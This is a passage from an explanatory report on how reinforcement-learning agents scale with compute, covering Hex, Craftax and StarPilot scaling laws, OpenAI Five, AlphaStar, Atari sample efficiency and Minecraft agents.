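Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some amount of compute, as it might if agents suddenly discovered a key insight, but found no jumps. Jones adds that this could be specific to Hex, which has very simple rules.

### Exchanging training for search

An agent can use compute for training or for searching when it plays, and Jones measured how much of one can replace the other. The Hex agents had searched 64 positions per move during training. Jones tested saved 9×9 agents with searches of 1 to 512 positions and compared combinations of training and search that gave equal strength. Ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much test-time compute, which is the compute used to run a trained system. If the network stays the same size, an agent that needed to search 64 positions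 would need to search only about four to play equally well after ten times as much training.

Whether extra training or extra search takes less compute depends on how much the agent will play. One of the 9×9 networks takes about 500,000 FLOP to evaluate a position, so a 64-position search takes 3.2 × 10⁷ FLOP. Raising the network's training compute from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP would add 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and save about 3 × 10⁷ per move, so the extra training would reduce total compute only after roughly 300 million moves. For just a few strong games, extra search takes less compute. Jones was surprised at first that so little search compute could replace training, but points out that a search has to solve only the position on the board, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

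Training compute alone does not determine an agent's strength, even in a game as simple as this one, so a forecaster would also need to know how much search the agent will do when it plays.

### The power law behind the Elo line

In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) trained AlphaZero agents on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into an upright grid to line up four, and have at most 7 possible moves per turn. In Pentago, players try to line up five. They also rotate a quarter of the board every turn, which allows up to 288 possible moves.

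In both games Elo again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until agents approached perfect play. Neumann and Gros explain that this line is a power law in another form. The Elo system amounts to giving each player a strength γ, so that player i's expected score against player j is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ), and a player's rating is 400 × log₁₀γ. If a tenfold increase in compute adds c Elo points, strength grows as C^α with α = c/400. The expected score then depends only on the ratio of the two agents' training compute:

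expected score = 1 / (1 + (Cⱼ/Cᵢ)^α)

They found α = 0.55 in both games, or 220 Elo per tenfold increase in compute. An agent with twice its opponent's compute would score about 59%. For Jones's Hex agents α is about 1.3, which gives 71%. Jones had rounded this to two thirds and noticed that the same figure comes from a very simple model in which each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins. That model implies α = 1, so it fits Hex loosely and doesn't fit the other two games.

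Connect Four and Pentago have similar exponents despite differing greatly in the number of available moves, so Neumann and Gros suggest that whole classes of games might share an exponent. Hex, with more than twice the slope, would belong to a different class. They do not know why Hex differs. The cause could be the game itself, or the fact that they varied only the width of their networks while Jones also varied depth. If the networks are the cause, the slope is not a property of the game. Neumann and Gros also left most training settings at their software's defaults, and they expect that tuning could change the exponents.

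Neumann and Gros also fitted a law for the best network size at each compute budget. If the law holds at the budgets of AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, DeepMind's networks were up to 100 times too small. Neumann and Gros are cautious about this result because Go and chess are much larger games and DeepMind used a different type of network. Smaller networks also run faster, which helps when time per move is limited. Without training runs on the larger games, we can't tell whether DeepMind chose the wrong size or the law doesn't transfer.

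### Measuring skill in units of compute

Most RL environments have one player and a score, so there are no matches from which to compute Elo. The average score can rise unevenly with skill, as it does in StarPilot. Hilton and colleagues therefore measured performance in units of compute. They define an agent's intrinsic performance as the minimum compute needed to train a network of any size in the same family to the same average score. Suppose that minimum is 10¹⁵ FLOP for an average of 10 points. Every agent that averages 10 points then has an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁵ FLOP, including one with an oversized network that used 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP.

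On this scale the irregular learning curves followed a regular law:

I^(−β) = (N_c/N)^(α_N) + (E_c/E)^(α_E)

I is intrinsic performance, N is again the number of parameters, and E is again the number of interactions with the environment. The other symbols are constants that the researchers fitted for each environment. The first term on the right is large when the network is too small, and the second is large when the agent has too little experience, so increasing only N or only E eventually stops helping. After excluding the early part of training, Hilton and colleagues found that the law held in three video games from the Procgen collection, a one-against-one version of the strategy game Dota 2, and a task of labelling handwritten digits.

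The law is useful for choosing a network size but cannot be used to forecast a score. Intrinsic performance is defined to equal compute for the best-sized network at each budget, so knowing that 10¹⁷ FLOP gives an intrinsic performance of 10¹⁷ does not tell us the score. Converting intrinsic performance into points requires a training run that has already reached that score. Hilton and colleagues accept this limit and look for environments with a measure that happens to vary smoothly. They found one in CoinRun, where the agent either reaches a coin or fails. The ratio of failures to successes fell in proportion to I^(−0.40) on the easy setting and I^(−0.48) on the hard one, where I is intrinsic performance. On the easy setting, ten times the compute would take an agent from one failure for every 10 successes to one for every 25.

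### Predicting larger runs in StarPilot and Craftax

In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zeyu Zheng and three colleagues at Google DeepMind went further and tested their predictions on runs ten and a hundred times larger than those they had fitted. They used A2C (advantage actor-critic), an algorithm from 2016 that does no search. Its network produces a probability for each action and an estimate V of the reward still to come. After a short stretch of play, 16 steps in these experiments, the algorithm compares what happened with what the network had expected:

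advantage = reward received + V(state reached) − V(starting state)

This leaves out a small discount on later rewards. Training makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The comparison is similar to the one in the tic-tac-toe example, with a network in place of the table.

The team trained agents on StarPilot and on Craftax, a game of exploring, gathering materials, crafting and fighting through a series of levels. Both games generate new layouts, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one. The team measured compute as FLOP per frame times the number of frames, excluding the compute used for simulation.

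They first found good settings for the learning algorithm at budgets from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ FLOP, and fitted laws for how these settings should change with the budget. To find the best network size at each budget, they then trained networks of several widths, with ten runs per width, and took the peak of a parabola fitted to the results. In Craftax, the best FLOP per frame grew as C^0.43, where C is the compute budget. With ten times the compute, the best network should therefore use 2.7 times as many FLOP per frame and train on 3.7 times as many frames.

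At 10¹⁸ FLOP, ten times beyond the fitted range, the predicted size was 31% too large in StarPilot and 3% too large in Craftax. The error lowered the rating by only 8 Elo in StarPilot but apparently by 25 in Craftax. A 3% difference in size should hardly matter, so most of those 25 points are probably noise, which gives some idea of how precise these ratings are.

Zheng and colleagues calculated the Elo ratings from simulated tournaments, running every trained agent on the same 1,024 reserved instances of each game. They treated each instance as a match between each pair of agents. The agent with the higher score won, and equal scores were a draw. They then converted the win rates into Elo, setting an agent that acts at random to zero. Winning by one point counts as much as winning by twenty, so irregularities in how a game awards points matter much less. The same kind of law fitted to average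 score extrapolated poorly in StarPilot and did not fit even the existing data in Craftax.

The fitted law for Craftax is Elo = 223.86 × log₁₀C − 1987. At 10¹⁹ FLOP it gives

223.86 × 19 − 1987 ≈ 2266

and the agents reached 2185.9. The table compares the predictions with the results in both games.

| | StarPilot | Craftax |
|---|---|---|
| Elo per tenfold increase in compute (fitted) | 241 | 224 |
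| Predicted at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1151.5 | 2043.0 |
| Best result at 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1110.7 | 2087.5 |
| Predicted at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1392.5 | 2266.8 |
| Result at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1312.3 | 2185.9 |

Both predictions at 10¹⁹ FLOP are about 80 Elo too high. An agent at the predicted level would have scored 61% against the one the team trained. The Craftax agents were as strong as the law predicts for about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the forecast was off by a factor of 2.3 in compute. That is a good result for a formula fitted to runs that used at most a hundredth of the compute.

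The law looks less accurate over the last step alone. From 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, Craftax agents gained 98 Elo, compared with a predicted 224. The two ratings seem to be on the same scale, since the team sets the random agent to zero and reports the results together, but the team does not state outright that the largest agents joined the same league as the others. The comparison is also slightly unfair, because the 10¹⁸ rating of 2087.5 is the best from many network sizes, while the team tried only one size at 10¹⁹. Using the predicted size at both budgets, the gain is 123 Elo, still only a little over half the predicted gain. StarPilot agents gained 202 Elo over the same step, compared with a predicted 241.

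Returns in Craftax may therefore have begun to diminish. One step is not enough to be sure, especially as the result at 10¹⁸ FLOP was above the line, which made the next gain look smaller. Extending the law to 10²⁰ FLOP would probably produce a larger error than the one at 10¹⁹.

### The Craftax record

The largest Craftax run scored 54.0%, which the team reports as a record. The best earlier published result was 20.6%. The team does not define the percentage, but it is presumably a share of the maximum reward. The run used 135 billion frames, about 34 times the 4 billion used for the earlier result. The team says this was deliberate, because they wanted to make the best use of compute rather than data.

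By the standards of recent AI, 10¹⁹ FLOP is very little. It matches the earlier example of a 7-hour run on one chip, although here the chip would have to receive 5.4 million frames a second, which requires simulators that also run on graphics chips. A ten-year-old algorithm more than doubled the record once it had enough experience and suitable settings. This supports the view that cheap computing makes competent agents affordable.

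*Craftax* (2024), the paper by Michael Matthews and colleagues that introduced this game, had reported little benefit from more experience. Their agent, which used a different algorithm, PPO, and a network with memory, performed about the same after 10 billion interactions as after 1 billion. It still did not reach the gnomish mines, one of the game's deeper levels. Reward rose faster near the end of both the short and the long runs, at about the same reward level, which Matthews and colleagues attribute to the learning-rate schedule. The two papers differ in algorithm, network and tuning, so comparing them does not show which of these made the difference. But a forecaster who had extrapolated from the 2024 runs would have predicted almost no gain from further training.

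### When a smaller network beats a larger one

The Craftax results also contain a reversal. Zheng and colleagues compared two networks at several budgets, and the larger one was ahead at 10¹⁴ FLOP, behind at 3 × 10¹⁴ and ahead again at 10¹⁵. Researchers usually expect that once a budget is big enough to favour the larger network, every bigger budget will too.

Their explanation is that agents replace one skill with another on the first level. On most levels an agent must defeat at least eight enemies to open the door to the next level. On the first level the door is always open, so fighting earns reward but is unnecessary. The door stands in the middle of a mountain and is hard to reach, so agents learn to fight first. At around 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, the agents learn to enter the dungeon behind the door, which earns more reward, and they stop fighting. They then don't need a larger network to hold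 both skills, and the smaller network has the advantage because it sees more frames for the same compute.

The agents' success rates at fighting and at entering the dungeon are consistent with this explanation, but it remains a conjecture. One could test it by closing the first door and checking whether the reversal disappears. Zheng and colleagues compare it to a problem that Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) analysed mathematically in *Ray Interference*.

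Ray interference requires two conditions. Skills must compete within one network, so that improving one tends to damage another, and the agent must generate its own training data, so that it learns little about things it rarely does. The simplest example has two situations, each with one correct action out of two. Let J₁ and J₂ be the agent's chances of acting correctly in each, and let a = J₁(1 − J₁) and b = J₂(1 − J₂). When the network shares one parameter between the situations, the chances change at these rates:

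- J₁ changes at the rate 2a² − ab
- J₂ changes at the rate 2b² − ab

If the agent is right half the time in one situation and a tenth of the time in the other, then a = 0.25 and b = 0.09. J₁ rises at a rate of 0.10 while J₂ falls at 0.006, so the agent gets worse at the skill it was already bad at. That skill starts to recover only when the other is nearly mastered, and by then progress is very slow, so the learning curve stays flat for a long time before it rises again. With eight skills, Schaul and colleagues saw a series of such plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to escape than the one before.

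Supervised learning avoids the problem because the training data include the right answers, so the program doesn't have to find the right action by luck before it can learn from it. The learning signal for a skill is proportional to 1 − J rather than J(1 − J), which makes it a hundred times stronger for a skill that the agent gets right 1% of the time (J = 0.01). This is a reason to expect smoother scaling from a language model learning to predict text than from an RL agent in a game with many competing skills.

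In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) later found a different kind of failure in board games. They trained AlphaZero agents on Checkers and on Oware, a game in which players capture each other's pieces. Elo rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The agents had not reached perfect play, since Oware agents with other training settings achieved higher ratings.

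They again argue that agents lose skills they had learned, this time because of how often each position occurs. In Oware and Checkers, the board empties as players capture pieces, so many games pass through the same few positions near the end. In Oware, larger networks became better at judging these late positions but worse at judging the opening, where good judgement matters much more. The largest network's errors on opening positions shrank early in training and then grew again. In Connect Four and Pentago, the board fills up, endings vary much more, and the scaling law held. The evidence is weaker for Checkers, where the unusual pattern of positions is harder to see. Neumann and Gros report that removing late positions from the training data does not solve the problem in Oware.

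These failures depend on details such as a door that starts open or a board that empties, which is why Zheng and colleagues doubt that every RL environment has a scaling law. They also think other algorithms might scale differently in the same game. They left the 10¹⁴ FLOP budget out of their fit for Craftax's training settings because of the reversal. They could do that because they had larger runs to compare it with, whereas someone whose largest run was 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP would have concluded that smaller networks were better.

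### What pilot runs can and cannot predict

From pilot runs of one algorithm in one environment, covering a hundredfold range of compute, researchers can predict the rating of a run a hundred times larger to within about 80 Elo and choose its network size and settings in advance. This is useful to anyone about to pay for the larger run, but it does not show that compute alone can forecast capability, because the pilot runs supply most of the information. Under Zheng and colleagues' laws, 10¹⁸ FLOP gives 1,152 Elo over random play in StarPilot and 2,043 in Craftax, and researchers could not have predicted either rating from the compute figure alone.

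A new environment needs new pilot runs. Hilton and colleagues found that the exponent relating the best network size to compute was similar for Dota 2 and the simplest version of the digit-labelling task. But a given network size became the best choice only after about 2,000 times as much training on Dota 2 as on the digit task, probably partly because rewards in Dota 2 arrive long after the actions that earned them. When they made training on the digit task consider rewards further into the future, the experience needed for 99% accuracy grew roughly linearly with that horizon. This relationship could eventually help to predict how much training a new environment will need. They warn, however, that the digit task requires no exploration, which is often the hard part elsewhere. Jones's work on larger Hex boards remains the clearest case of predicting results on a harder task, and it required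 results from several smaller boards with the same rules.

Predicting a specific skill is harder still. An agent with an Elo of 2,186 usually outscores the others in its league, but we can't tell from the rating whether it can open a particular door or defeat a particular enemy. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their ratings have no direct meaning in terms of the task. In Craftax, agents had little success entering the dungeon up to 10¹⁴ FLOP, but by 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP they had learned to enter it and were avoiding fights. Extrapolating each skill from the smaller runs would have predicted agents that fought better and stayed on the first level.

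## Dota 2, Atari and Minecraft: more compute against better learning algorithms

The StarPilot and Craftax agents improved predictably partly because the researchers kept one algorithm and varied the compute. In harder games, laboratories have usually changed the algorithm as well. Some gave a known method far more experience, while others redesigned the method to learn more from each frame. Dota 2 is the best-documented case of the first approach. Researchers have tried both approaches on the same Atari games, which makes it possible to compare how much compute each one used.

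### A known algorithm at large scale

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five try to destroy a building in each other's base. Games last about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's agent, OpenAI Five, acted on every fourth frame, so it took about 20,000 steps a game, compared with the usual 80 moves in chess and 150 in Go. Each team sees only the part of the map near its own units. At a typical step, the agent chose from 8,000 to 80,000 actions.

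*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI trained OpenAI Five. OpenAI used an existing algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), which is related to the actor-critic method from the StarPilot experiments but limits how far one update can move the policy. OpenAI Five learned by self-play, with 80% of its games against its current version and 20% against older ones. Each update used 1 to 3 million timesteps of play. At the peak, 1,536 GPUs computed the updates and about as many more chose the actions. The games ran on ordinary processors, and OpenAI reported using 128,000 cores in 2018.

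OpenAI trained OpenAI Five for about 180 days between June 30, 2018 and April 22, 2019. On April 13, it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. The following week OpenAI let the public play against it, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Opponents abandoned 3,140 of those games, and it won 99.0% of the rest. The game was somewhat simpler than the one professionals play. OpenAI supported only 17 of the 117 characters, removed a few items, and left tasks such as buying equipment to hand-written scripts.

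Berner and colleagues estimate the training compute up to the OG match at 770 petaflop/s-days, give or take 50. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a whole day, so the total is

770 × 10¹⁵ × 86,400 ≈ 6.7 × 10²² FLOP

or between a fifth and a half of AlphaGo Zero's. A current chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would need about 46,000 hours. If such a chip rents for $3 an hour (an assumed price, for illustration), the bill is about $140,000. A project that needed one of the best-funded laboratories in the world in 2018 would now be affordable for many university groups, at least as far as this part of the work goes.

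However, the figure covers only the updates to the network, which accounted for about 30% of the cost. Choosing actions during play took another 30%, running the games 30%, and other overheads 10%. OpenAI's 128,000 cores produced 180 years of play a day, and by April 2019 the agent had about 45,000 years of experience. A thousand current chips could compute the updates in two days, but playing 45,000 years of Dota in that time would take about 16 million of those cores. The cost of running the games depends on the price of ordinary processors, so cheaper AI chips do little to reduce it.

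### How much of the skill came from scale

OpenAI's 2018 announcement, quoted in NVIDIA's *AI Learns to Play Dota 2 with Human Precision*, says that running PPO at large scale had worked "without fundamental advances, contrary to our own expectations". The agent was then beating amateur teams, but in August 2018 it lost to professionals at The International, the game's annual championship. OpenAI attributes the agent's improvement by April 2019 to eight times more training compute, mainly from training for longer. The version that beat OG won 99.9% of its games against the August version.

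This is strong evidence that compute mattered, though other things changed too. Just after the August defeat, OpenAI enlarged the network from 44 million to 157 million parameters, and over the following months it gave the agent new observations and actions. The August version was also at a disadvantage in the comparison because it had learned an older edition of the game. And the agent relied on people to decide what was worth pursuing. Team members who knew Dota designed a reward for things like collecting resources as well as for winning, and Berner and colleagues say these extra signals were important for successful training.

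OpenAI used some of the compute to finish training sooner. In small tests of early training, it raised the batch size eightfold, from about 123,000 timesteps to 983,000, and the agent needed 2.5 times fewer updates to reach a given skill level. Since each update used eight times as much compute, the total compute rose by a factor of 8 / 2.5 = 3.2. Berner and colleagues suspect that large batches help more later in training, when the problem gets harder, but did not test this.

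### Rerun: the same skill for a fifth of the compute

After the OG match, OpenAI trained a second agent from scratch using the final versions of the code, network and game. This run, called Rerun, lasted from May to July 2019 and used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days of compute. It won more than 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five and was still improving when OpenAI stopped it.

| | OpenAI Five, at the OG match | Rerun |
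|---|---|---|
| Training period | June 2018 to April 2019 | May to July 2019 |
| Network updates (FLOP) | 6.7 × 10²² | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Hours on one current chip | 46,000 | 9,000 |

The saving is fivefold with the same basic algorithm, about as much as four years of falling chip prices would bring.

The explanation lies in how OpenAI Five was built. The team changed the network, the training settings or the game about every two weeks, and Valve, the game's publisher, also released new versions. Starting again each time would have cost too much, so the team developed a procedure it called surgery, which fits the old parameters into the new network without any loss of skill, and used it more than twenty times. As a result, the agent spent months learning older versions of Dota, with settings the team later improved. Surgery may also have harmed the agent, since OpenAI Five levelled off at a lower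 skill than Rerun reached.

Better ideas explain only part of the factor of five, because Rerun also avoided the detours of the first run. OpenAI could not have saved the money by doing Rerun first, since Rerun depended on lessons from the ten-month run, as Berner and colleagues point out. The knowledge that let Rerun use a fifth of the compute had itself taken compute to acquire. The practical difficulty for a forecaster is that two agents from one laboratory, trained within a year of each other on the same game, needed amounts of compute that differed fivefold, and the one with less compute was better.

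### What compute did not supply in StarCraft

DeepMind's AlphaStar plays StarCraft II, in which each player runs an economy and directs hundreds of units against an opponent whose forces are mostly hidden. The agent has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how AlphaStar's networks first learned to imitate people by predicting their actions in 971,000 recorded games by the top 22% of players.

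Reinforcement learning came afterwards, in a league of twelve agents that trained for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's TPU devices. Ordinary self-play can cycle between strategies in StarCraft, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Some of the league's agents therefore trained only to find weaknesses in the others. The final agents ranked above 99.8% of human players on the official server, compared with 84% for the networks that had only imitated people.

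To find out how much the human games contributed, DeepMind trained versions that used them to different degrees. These are the Elo ratings, on a scale where a program that never acts has 0:

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None: reinforcement learning from scratch | 149 |
| Imitation, no reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitator | 1020 |
| The same, with a penalty for straying from human-like play | 1400 |
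| The same, with rewards for following strategies taken from human games | 1540 |

The game's weakest built-in opponent, "very easy", has a rating of 418. By the Elo formula, the agent that learned from scratch would score about 18% against it. Even with a good starting point, reinforcement learning added only 84 points without the penalty that kept the agent close to human play.

Vinyals and colleagues explain this as a problem of exploration. Building aircraft takes a precise sequence of actions over thousands of steps, and an agent that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse than before if it builds a few aircraft and uses them clumsily. Random variation almost never leads to skilful use of aircraft, whereas the human recordings show that it is possible. DeepMind (2019) confirms that every league run starts with agents that have learned by imitation.

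The test versions trained for only 10¹⁰ steps. At the full system's rate of about 50,000 steps a second, each agent processed about 1.9 × 10¹¹ steps in 44 days, counting every piece of experience twice. The tests were therefore between a twentieth and a tenth as long as the real run, and the agent without human data might have improved a good deal with more time. The experiment shows that compute did not make up for the missing human data at this one amount of training. It also makes OpenAI Five's training without human recordings less impressive than it first appears, because its hand-designed reward gave it some of the guidance that AlphaStar took from replays.

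### Atari with more and more frames

Researchers have used the games of the Atari 2600, a console from 1977, as a standard test since the early 2010s. They report a human-normalised score:

(agent's score − random agent's score) / (human score − random agent's score)

so 0% is random play and 100% matches a human tester who had about two hours of practice. DeepMind's DQN (2015) was the first agent to do well across most of the games. Its network estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s. Training moves each estimate toward

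r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward r just received plus the value of the best action in the next state s′, slightly reduced by the factor γ. DQN trained on 200 million frames per game, about 925 hours of play at normal speed.

*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) found that over the next five years the largest number of frames used per game rose 450-fold to 90 billion, or nearly 48 years of play, doubling about every seven months. By 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 had passed the human score on all 57 standard games. Training time fell over the same period because developers ran many copies of each game in parallel. DQN took 9.5 days to process 200 million frames, and at that speed 90 billion would have taken almost twelve years. MuZero, a DeepMind agent from 2019, processed 20 billion frames in 12 hours on tens of TPUs, about 1,900 times as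 many per second as DQN.

To estimate how much the extra frames contributed, Dorner compared progress with and without a limit on frames. The best median score doubled about every 12 months with no limit, and about every 23 months among agents that trained on no more than 200 million frames. Dorner concludes that about half of the total progress came from using more experience, and the other half from better algorithms together with more compute per frame. Both trends rest on few data points, and the split assumes that the contributions add up. That assumption is doubtful because DQN, judging from its learning curve, might not have improved at all with billions of frames, so the extra experience may have been useful only to later algorithms.

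Dorner's main result is that the number of frames successive algorithms needed to reach DQN's median score halved every 11 months. For other target scores, it halved every 10 to 18 months. In simulated control tasks, such as making a two-legged figure walk, sample efficiency doubled every 5 to 24 months when the agent received exact positions and every 4 to 9 months when it received images. These rates mostly compare well with Moore's law. They can't last, because if the trend on one of the walking tasks continued, an agent would learn from a single frame within six and a half years.

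Dorner took the estimates from published learning curves and did not retrain any agents. Early researchers had little reason to use fewer frames, so some of the trend may reflect changing priorities. For example, Dorner notes that Rainbow, a 2017 successor to DQN, later became more than ten times as sample-efficient when other researchers adjusted its settings, without a new algorithm.

### Atari from two hours of play

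Since 2019 many researchers have used the Atari 100k benchmark, which limits an agent to 100,000 steps per game (400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play). The table shows scores from DQN to the agents built for this limit. The figures for DQN, EfficientZero and BBF come from 26 games, and those for MuZero and Agent57 come from 57.

| Agent | Frames per game | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
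| DQN, 2015 | 200 million | median 96%, mean 220% |
| MuZero, 2019 | 200 million | median 731% |
| Agent57, 2020 | up to 90 billion | above 100% in every game |
| EfficientZero, 2021 | 400,000 | median 109%, mean 194% |
| BBF, 2023 | 400,000 | above 100% on average, leaving out the best and worst quarters of runs |

EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero. MuZero trains a network to predict what will follow from each action in a game, then runs a Monte Carlo tree search using those predictions. MuZero needs a lot of experience to do this well. Its median score was 23% when Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) gave it only 400,000 frames in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*.

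"Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data", which introduced EfficientZero, attributes MuZero's weakness on small amounts of data to its training signal. MuZero's model learns from rewards, values and move choices. These provide only a few numbers per step, and in many games the reward is usually zero. EfficientZero also compares its model's predicted state with the actual next state. Each state consists of at least several hundred numbers, so the model learns much more from each frame.

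Another change concerns the timing of rewards. In Pong it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to say on exactly which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero predicts the sum of rewards over the next few steps instead of the reward at each one. The last change deals with old recordings, which reflect the play of an earlier and weaker agent. EfficientZero relies on fewer of the recorded rewards when a recording is old, and runs a fresh search to estimate the rest. Ye and colleagues removed the changes one at a time:

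| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero | 194% | 109% |
| Without the comparison of predicted and actual states | 88% | 34% |
| Without the summed rewards | 148% | 55% |
| Without the correction for old recordings | 147% | 84% |
| MuZero on the same frames | 56% | 23% |

The mean score somewhat overstates how well EfficientZero played overall. It scored 14 times the human level in Breakout, and that game accounts for 55 of the 194 percentage points in the mean. EfficientZero beat the human tester in 14 of the 26 games. In Private Eye, it scored 97 points, while the tester scored 69,571.

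BBF, introduced in *Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023), reaches a similar level without search or a model of the game. It builds on SR-SPR, a descendant of DQN, and like DQN it stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. DQN updates its network once every four steps, while BBF makes eight updates per step and has a deeper and wider network. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient and the more frequent updates as the second, and both use more compute per frame.

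But this compute is useful only in combination with other changes. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network in SR-SPR without changing anything else, its performance collapsed. A network that goes over a small amount of experience many times tends to fit its earliest experience too closely and then has trouble learning anything new. To counter this, BBF resets part of the network every 40,000 updates. It moves the image-processing layers halfway toward random values, restarts the final layers completely, and relearns from the stored experience. With resets and several smaller changes, performance kept rising as the network grew to four times the standard width, then levelled off. The changes also helped in 29 games not used during development, so they are probably not specific to the benchmark.

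Progress since then looks slower. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) still uses BBF as its starting point. In Alien, BBF averaged 1,092 points, a scaled-up BBF 1,088, and a version that combines several networks 1,205. The differences between the three agents are small compared with the variation between runs, and all three are far below the human score of 7,128. For hard games, researchers still rely on long training. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports its main results on ten difficult games after 200 million frames each, the same number that DQN used in 2015.

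### Diamonds in Minecraft

To get a diamond in Minecraft, a player has to collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, smelt the iron, make a better pickaxe and dig deep underground. An agent acting at random will practically never do all this. Two well-known projects trained agents that could do it, using different resources. OpenAI's VPT (2022) learned to imitate people from a huge collection of gameplay videos, and OpenAI then improved it by reinforcement learning. DreamerV3 (2023) used no human recordings. Like MuZero, it learned a model of the game from its own play, but it used the model to practise on imagined sequences of events, whereas MuZero searches through its model before each move.

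VPT replaced exploration with human effort, much as AlphaStar did, and needed enough compute to process the videos. DreamerV3 learned from its own play instead of videos, and needed compute to learn and run a model. Scale helped DreamerV3 too. Schwarzer and colleagues note that larger versions of its model gave steadily better final performance.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, combines the two approaches by building a model of the game from recordings and practising inside it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) presents it as the first agent to obtain diamonds after learning only from recordings, with no practice in the real game. It did substantially better than the version of VPT that learned only from recordings, using a hundredth of the data. It also made iron pickaxes almost three times as often as an agent built on Gemma 3, a general Google model already trained on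 images and text, so in this game a model of how the world responds to actions helped more than broad knowledge from elsewhere.

But a hundredfold cut in data does not imply a similar cut in compute. Dreamer 4 represents each Minecraft frame as 256 tokens, small blocks of numbers that the network processes together, and takes in 192 frames at a time, or about 49,000 tokens. Each imagined frame also requires computation, though it doesn't count as recorded data.

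### Whether fewer frames meant fewer operations

On Atari, BBF roughly matches DQN's score with 1/500 of the frames but, by a rough estimate, about 1/16 of the updates. DQN's 200 million frames are 50 million steps, and one update every four steps gives 12.5 million updates. BBF takes 100,000 steps with eight updates each, or 800,000 updates.

Each of BBF's updates also takes more compute. Making every layer four times as wide multiplies the arithmetic in most layers by about 16, because each has four times as many inputs and four times as many outputs. This roughly cancels the saving from making fewer updates. BBF also learns to predict its own future states, which takes additional compute. The estimate is too crude to show whether the total rose or fell, but it rules out anything like a 500-fold saving in compute.

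BBF's results show the same trade-off within a single algorithm. With two updates per step instead of eight, BBF reached DQN's level in under 200,000 steps, or fewer than 400,000 updates. Halving the frames therefore took at least twice as many updates. The retuned Rainbow agents are another example. Dorner mentions that they used up to 32 times as much compute per frame and were more than ten times as sample-efficient, so their total compute may have tripled.

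Better algorithms can save compute as well as frames. Schwarzer and colleagues list what several agents cost to train on the same 400,000 frames:

| Agent | Hardware and time per run | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| IRIS | half an A100 for a week | 84 |
| EfficientZero | 4 GPUs and 512 processor cores for 8.5 hours | 34 |
| SR-SPR | a quarter of an A100 for 24 hours | 6 |
| BBF | half an A100 for 10 hours | 5 |

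BBF scores about as well as EfficientZero using a seventh of the GPU time and one processor core instead of 512. It scores twice as well as SR-SPR using about the same GPU time, but comparing the agents by frame count alone would show neither difference.

Whether an agent can use extra compute to learn from less experience depends on its algorithm. OpenAI Five could not, because its algorithm, PPO, learns from its current policy's own play and works poorly with old data. Berner and colleagues found that using each piece of Dota experience two or three times slowed learning by half, and that using it eight times could prevent the agent from ever becoming competent. Dorner found that almost all improvements in sample efficiency came from algorithms that can learn from old data. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how hard experience is to collect. In Craftax, where frames are easy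 to generate, a simple algorithm set the record by using 34 times as many. For a robot or a medical treatment, each trial takes time and money, so it makes sense to use more compute on each one.

The sample-efficient agents use about as much compute as DQN did and get the same skill from far less experience. They therefore do not show that algorithms have made compute unimportant, but they do count against the claim that compute growth accounts for most progress. If BBF needs no more arithmetic than DQN, a laboratory in 2015 could have trained it in a similar time, provided the larger network fitted in memory. In that case, the hardware existed years before the software, as it did in chess.

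Faster chips probably did more for the search that led to BBF than for the training of BBF itself. To judge each design choice, Schwarzer and colleagues averaged 15 runs on each of 26 games, or 390 runs in total. At 5 GPU-hours per run, testing one version of the agent took 1,950 GPU-hours, and they tested many versions. If each run had taken 9.5 days, as DQN's did in 2015, testing one version would have taken about ten years of machine time.

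## Robot control: what happened when the simulator moved onto the graphics chip

In 2018, OpenAI Five raised doubts that faster AI chips would help RL agents, because it ran its practice games on 128,000 CPU cores and used only 256 GPUs. At that year's cloud prices, the cores cost 5 to 10 times as much as the GPUs, so free GPUs would have cut the total bill by only 9% to 17%. Cloud CPU prices were also falling slowly, by about 11% a year from 2012 to 2017, or 45% in total. If advanced agents need simulators that run best on CPUs, CPU prices could hold back progress.

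By the end of the Dota project, running the games accounted for about 30% of the cost, but even that share limits the savings from better AI chips. If everything except the games became free, the total would fall only by a factor of 3.3. In robotics, researchers avoided this limit by rewriting the simulator to run on the GPU as well.

### Keeping the whole loop on one chip

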